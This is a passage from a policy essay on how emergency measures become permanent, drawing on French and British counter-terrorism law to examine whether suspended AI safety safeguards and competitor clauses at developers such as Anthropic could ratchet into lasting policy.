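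None of this would prevent the government from buying from a less demanding supplier, as the Pentagon did. Only a restriction that binds the government itself could do that. If Congress had banned the use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans, for example, "all lawful uses" would not have included it, and the Pentagon and Anthropic would have had one less point of dispute.

A developer can prepare for government pressure by promising to tell its board and independent trustees about every request to lower a safeguard or hold back a model. It could also promise to publish the number of requests each year, as many technology companies do with government demands for users' data. Some requests will involve classified information, so at least a few trustees would need security clearances. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be the obvious body to receive these reports.

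## How do temporary exceptions become permanent?

The order that shut down two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted 18 days, but other emergency measures have outlived their crises by decades. Scholars call this pattern a ratchet. *Accommodating emergencies*, a 2003 article by Posner and Adrian Vermeule, explains the theory before attacking it. According to the theory, the executive gains power in each emergency at the expense of constitutional protections. Afterwards it gives back only some of that power, or none, so it enters the next emergency with more power than it had before the last one.

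For a ratchet to work, something must stop the powers from falling back. There are at least five possibilities:

- People grow used to the measure and stop objecting.
- Agencies or firms come to depend on it.
- Officials find a new reason for it when the old one fades.
- Legislators copy it into ordinary law.
- The next government or the next crisis takes the existing level as normal.

### France, 2015 to 2021

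On November 13, 2015, terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris, and the government declared a state of emergency that night. This allowed officials to search homes without a judge's approval and the interior minister to place people under house arrest. Only Parliament could extend the emergency beyond 12 days. The National Assembly approved a first extension of three months by 551 votes to 6, according to JURIST's *France parliament votes to extend state of emergency* (2015).

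Parliament extended the emergency five more times. Gauvain's (2017) report for the Assembly's law committee, *renforçant la sécurité intérieure et la lutte contre le terrorisme*, gives the dates and the number of house-arrest orders.

| Period began | Main reason | House-arrest orders signed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | The Paris attacks | 350 |
| February 2016 | The continuing threat | 72 |
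| May 2016 | The European football championship and the Tour de France | 82 |
| July 2016 | The attack in Nice | 115 |
| December 2016 | The coming elections | 89 |
| July 2017 | Time to pass a permanent law | No figure given |

The minister used the power to sign far fewer orders in the fifth period than in the first, although the fifth was longer. The government still did not find the power any easier to give up.

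Terrorists killed 239 people in France between 2015 and September 2017, so the government's reasons for extending the state of emergency were not mere pretexts. But a large country nearly always has a tournament or an election coming up, and a government that can cite such events will seldom run out of reasons for an extension. The French government also used its emergency powers for other purposes, putting 24 climate activists under house arrest two weeks after the Paris attacks, before an international climate conference.

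In December 2016, Parliament also set aside a rule that might have ended the emergency. Under the French law on emergencies, an extension lapses 15 days after the government resigns, and French governments resign after national elections. Parliament made an exception to this rule for the 2017 elections, according to Mercier's Senate committee report, *prorogeant l'application de la loi n° 55-385 du 3 avril 1955* (2017). The Assembly approved the extension by 288 votes to 32, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Scrutin public no 1362*. Only 325 of the 577 deputies took part, compared with at least 557 in November 2015. The drop suggests that extensions had become routine, though attendance depends on many things.

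Mercier also describes an earlier plan to end the emergency. In June 2016, Parliament gave prosecutors and police new permanent powers, which the government had presented as a way to end the emergency that summer. After a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice on July 14, the government dropped its plan to end the emergency, but the new powers stayed. A year later, another government proposed more permanent powers, again as a way to end the emergency.

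The Assembly passed the new law at its first reading in October 2017 by 415 votes to 127 (Assemblée nationale, *Scrutin public no 138*, 2017). The emergency ended on November 1. The law turned four emergency powers into ordinary ones, allowing officials to set up security zones around events, close places of worship, restrict individuals' movements and search homes.

The permanent powers were weaker than the emergency ones. During the emergency, the minister could confine people to their homes for up to 12 hours a day and make them report to the police three times a day. Under the new law, he could only make them stay within a larger area and report once a day, for at most 12 months. A home search now required a judge's approval. According to Sénat's *Compte rendu analytique officiel* (2017), the senator in charge of the bill, Philippe Bas, complained that the new law gave the state fewer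 means of fighting terrorism than the emergency did and was more open to objection on grounds of liberty. A mild power can be more worrying than a harsh one if it never ends. The legal scholar Beaussonie wrote that the exceptional law had finally become the ordinary law.

France's highest administrative court unintentionally strengthened the case for the permanent law. It had repeatedly warned that the emergency could not go on forever and that the state should meet a lasting threat with ordinary legal tools, and Gauvain cited these warnings in favour of the bill. A strict limit on exceptions can therefore encourage people to change the rule instead.

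The four powers were due to expire at the end of 2020. Parliament extended them to July 2021 because of the pandemic, and the government then asked to make them permanent. Assemblée nationale's *relatif à la prévention d'actes de terrorisme et au renseignement* (2021), the government's bill, argued that the powers had been very useful to the administration. It added that only about 50 people were under individual restrictions at any one time and that courts seldom overturned the decisions.

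It is hard to see what usage figures would have counted as evidence against the powers, because the government took light use as a sign of official restraint, and heavy use would have suggested that the state needed them. The first article of *LOI no 2021-998 du 30 juillet 2021* (Journal officiel, 2021) repealed the powers' expiry date. The bill would also have doubled the maximum length of the restrictions for some people leaving prison, but the Constitutional Council struck that part down.

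### Britain, 1974 to 2011

On November 21, 1974, during the Irish Republican Army (IRA) campaign against British rule in Northern Ireland, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later, after about a day of debate and with almost no opposition, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act. The Act banned the IRA in Great Britain, let ministers exclude suspects from the mainland, and let the police hold people for up to seven days without charge. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, called the combination of powers "unprecedented in peacetime". The powers would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed them.

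The UK Parliament kept renewing the temporary powers in the Prevention of Terrorism Act 1974 and replaced the Act with new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989. The 1976 version required a renewal vote only once a year, and the 1984 version extended the detention power to international terrorism. The 1984 version could last no more than five years even with renewals, a limit the 1989 version dropped.

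The *Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1989* (1989) remained in force until February 19, 2001. Parliament last renewed it through the *Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1989 (Continuance) Order 2000* (2000), while already considering a permanent replacement, the Terrorism Act 2000. By then, "temporary" legislation had lasted 26 years. Britain made these powers permanent after the IRA declared a ceasefire and most parties in Northern Ireland signed a peace agreement. Ministers now justified them by pointing to international terrorism and violent extremists at home.

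The Labour Party had voted against renewing the temporary Act for much of the 1980s and early 1990s, but wrote the permanent one after it came to power. One possible explanation is that new leaders who inherit extra powers have less reason to return to the old rules while they are establishing control, as the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney suggest in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019).

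Some of Britain's rules became less strict. Parliament let the exclusion power lapse in 1998, and under the permanent Act a judge instead of a minister had to approve longer detentions. But the time limit on detention rose from seven days to 14 in 2003 and 28 in 2006. The House of Commons had rejected a proposal for 90 days in 2005, by 322 votes to 291. Because the 28-day limit needed regular renewal, a new government could easily reverse it by letting it lapse in January 2011. The limit returned to 14 days, which was still twice the 1974 limit.

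### Higgs and the growth of government

The economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known account of the ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the US government since the late nineteenth century. He described crises in five stages: normal life, rapid expansion, a period at full size, retrenchment and a new normal. Government shrinks in the fourth stage but remains larger than it would have been without the crisis. Higgs cared more about the range of government's powers than about its spending. He also thought crises change people's beliefs, because those who have lived with a new kind of control come to see it as legitimate.

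The US income tax fits his account well. During the Second World War, the number of people who paid it grew from about 4 million to more than 40 million, and employers began deducting it from wages. Both changes outlasted the war. Governments can also use wartime laws in later crises. In 1933, Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy.

Federal spending fits this pattern less well. It rose from about 10% of the economy in 1940 to about 43% at its World War II peak, then fell to about 11% in 1948. Spending soon rose again, but largely because of the Cold War.

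Higgs's theory is hard to test because it requires an estimate of how large the government would have become without the crisis. Voters might eventually have demanded old-age pensions or a broader income tax anyway. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste*, a study of US state regulation during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that regulatory restrictions grew by 0.41% between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72% between 2020 and 2021. This shows faster growth during a crisis, but to show a ratchet, researchers would need to find that the extra rules stayed after the pandemic.

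### Emergencies and democratic decline

In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. They combined records of declared emergencies with democracy ratings from a project that surveys more than 3,000 experts. The ratings showed 54 cases in which democracy had declined substantially or broken down. After adjusting for other factors, such as economic development and inequality, Lührmann and Rooney found that a democracy was 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency.

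A revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), puts the increase at 75%. It covers the same countries and years, so the difference shows how much the estimate depends on the method. Both figures are relative increases. If a democracy normally had a 2% chance of starting to decline in a given year, an emergency would raise that to 3.2% on the first estimate and 3.5% on the second. Most democracies under an emergency would still not start to decline, but 86% of the declines that coincided with an emergency ended in democratic collapse.

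These figures do not show that emergencies cause the decline. A coup attempt or an economic collapse may lead to an emergency and also damage democracy directly. A leader who already intends to take more power may declare an emergency as a first step. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. In Turkey, President Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016, and his government jailed more than 40,000 people and dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs. It is hard to say how much of this he would have done anyway.

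The study also measures the health of a democracy, not whether particular powers outlast a crisis. Turkey's emergency formally ended in July 2018, but a week later parliament passed a law that kept several of the emergency powers for three more years. That law is better evidence of a ratchet effect than the country's democracy rating.

*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* examines three ways terrorism might damage a democracy, and tentatively concludes that a growing security apparatus and populist politics are more likely to do so than emergency powers.

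### Posner and Vermeule's objections

Posner and Vermeule do not deny that emergencies increase executive power. Vermeule (2008) asks whether executives receive more new authority than rational legislators would give them. In their 2003 article, he and Posner argue that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets emergency powers grow but prevents them from shrinking. They add that people would hesitate to grant such powers if they expected them to last forever. They think technological and demographic changes explain the growth of executive power better than repeated crises do. They also note that individual rights may have expanded over the long run, and that governments gave up many wartime powers.

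The French and British cases suggest possible ways that temporary exceptions become permanent, but Posner and Vermeule could reasonably call the same events learning. In 2017, French legislators set an expiry date for the powers, then received yearly evaluations and decided the powers were worth keeping. A review counts as learning only if it could have ended differently. The French government's argument based on how little the powers were used makes that doubtful, though the court later denied the government some of what it wanted.

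Permanent changes may also be good. Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, point out that the American Civil War led to the end of slavery and the Great Depression to social security. An emergency can break up a bad status quo that nobody could change before. An AI developer might similarly add monitoring after a cyberattack and keep it. Emergencies can therefore permanently tighten safeguards as well as loosen them, so it helps to ask who gains from each change.

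### A wartime measure that ended

Britain introduced identity cards in September 1939, at the start of the Second World War. The government needed them for conscription, security and rationing, but kept them after the war. By 1950, 39 government bodies were using the register behind the cards, and police routinely asked to see people's cards.

In December 1950, a British motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his identity card to the police. A court convicted him, and he lost his appeal the following June, but he received no punishment. The Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, criticised the police for using a wartime law in this way and said it turned law-abiding people into lawbreakers. Winston Churchill's government abolished the cards in February 1952.

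France also gave up most of its pandemic powers. In May 2022, *L'état d'urgence comme nouvelle normalité politique* (2022), an article from the French human rights organisation LDH, described emergency rule as a new political normality. It cited laws of 2020 and 2021 that were supposed to manage the exit from the health emergency but created "transitional" regimes instead. Parliament ended those regimes less than three months after the article appeared.

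These cases support Posner and Vermeule, because the British government abolished identity cards even though agencies had come to depend on them. They also suggest that a reversal is likely when a measure affects most voters. Everyone in Britain had to carry a card, and everyone in France had lived under lockdowns and curfews, so many voters wanted the measures to end. The French counter-terrorism powers, by contrast, restricted about 50 people at a time, and the public had little sympathy for most of them.

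Suspending an AI safeguard would probably attract even less opposition. Most users notice a filter only when it refuses a request, so they might welcome its removal, and the people put at greater risk would not know that they were.

### What could make an AI exception last?

A developer's customers, including government departments, could come to depend on a model with loosened safeguards. Suppose a company turns off some of its cybersecurity filters for 30 days so that security firms can respond to an attack. The firms build products that rely on the model's unfiltered answers. When the company restores the filters, those products stop working and the firms, which are paying customers, complain.

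Customer pressure can delay the withdrawal of a model, though it may not prevent it. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. Users protested, and the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. No safeguard was at stake, but a developer that suspends a safety commitment could face similar pressure when the suspension is due to end. It could reduce that pressure by giving only a few customers access during the suspension and stating the end date in their contracts.

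The clearest example of a temporary exception becoming permanent is one that allows model weights to be copied. Nobody can recall the copies, so the exception lasts even if no one grows used to it or votes to keep it.

Competition could also stop developers from restoring a safeguard. Suppose company A suspends its biological-weapons filters for 30 days. Company B has a clause that lets it match a less careful rival, so it lowers its own filters two weeks later. When A's suspension ends, A can argue that keeping its filters off adds little marginal risk because B's model is also unprotected. B can say the same about A, so each company can truthfully cite the other as its reason even though the original emergency is over.

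When one developer suspends a safeguard, its rivals may lower theirs in response, and the developer may then cite those rivals as a reason to continue its suspension. Countries at war don't have quite this problem, because one country's detention law seldom gives another a legal reason to copy it. A developer could avoid the problem by disregarding rivals that lowered their safeguards in response to its suspension when it decides whether to continue, or by comparing its models with the tools available on a fixed earlier date.

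People may also come to believe that a suspended safeguard was never needed. Suppose the safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is then 99% with the safeguard off and 99.9% with it on. A quiet year is therefore almost no evidence about whether the safeguard works, but it would probably feel like evidence to the staff who got through it. The French government treated its experience with the new powers as a reason to keep them, and a company might do the same.

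An exception can also become permanent when a developer approves each new model because it is hardly more dangerous than the last. If the developer released the last model under an exception, this comparison carries the lower standard over to the new one. To prevent this, the developer would have to compare new models with the most recent one that met the normal rule.

It is less clear that companies would keep inventing new reasons to extend an old suspension. They might not need to, because they can always cite competition. A simple protection would be to let trustees renew a suspension only for its original reason and require a new request for any other. Under that rule, the French government could not have cited a football tournament to extend the emergency it declared after the Paris attacks.

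### Does Anthropic's policy show a ratchet?

The changes to Anthropic's policy look like a ratchet. In 2024 a general competitor clause replaced the narrow emergency clause of 2023, and since February 2026 competitors have been part of the ordinary rule on when Anthropic will delay a model. As in France, the exception became part of the normal rules in a milder and more detailed form.

A small amendment in 2025 also resembles the French decision to set aside the rule on resignations. On May 14, Anthropic narrowed its main security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic published the amendment and called it minor, but it loosened the requirement eight days before the company first applied the standard to a model.

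However, a ratchet effect requires a crisis, and Anthropic did not declare one. There is no confirmed use of its 2023 or 2024 clause, so there is no known temporary measure that it failed to end. It also announced each major change and gave reasons.

Some of the changes have strengthened safety commitments, so the pattern is not purely one of loosening. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, because it had promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. In April, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers and to receive regular briefings. Anthropic's biological-weapons safeguards also remain part of the policy.

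Open revision is therefore the better explanation of Anthropic's changes, but the changes can still do harm. Across the three main versions, Anthropic's promise to stop even if rivals continue has weakened each time, while its promises to report and to accept review have generally strengthened. The company has kept the commitments that disadvantage it less in a race and loosened the one that could disadvantage it most. Lasting competition could produce that result without any emergency.

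Competitor clauses, which reserve a developer's right to match a careless rival, may become harder to remove as they spread across the industry. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all added or broadened such clauses between October 2024 and April 2025. The timing does not prove that they copied one another, because METR had already proposed such a clause and all three companies faced the same competition. But once several developers have reserved this right, each has less reason to give it up alone.

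### Safeguards that came back

No developer is known to have deliberately suspended a safeguard in an emergency and later restored it. The closest example is a reversal in a policy's text. Google DeepMind removed its broad competitor clause in September 2025, seven months after adding it. The company may still consider other developers' models when it judges some risks, but the removal shows that a developer can withdraw such a clause while competition continues.

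Anthropic restored the biological-weapons filters on its contractor platforms after they had been off for eleven months, but a software fault had disabled them. Nobody had argued for leaving them off or knowingly built anything that depended on their absence. If the filters had been suspended deliberately for that long, people would have had time to do both.
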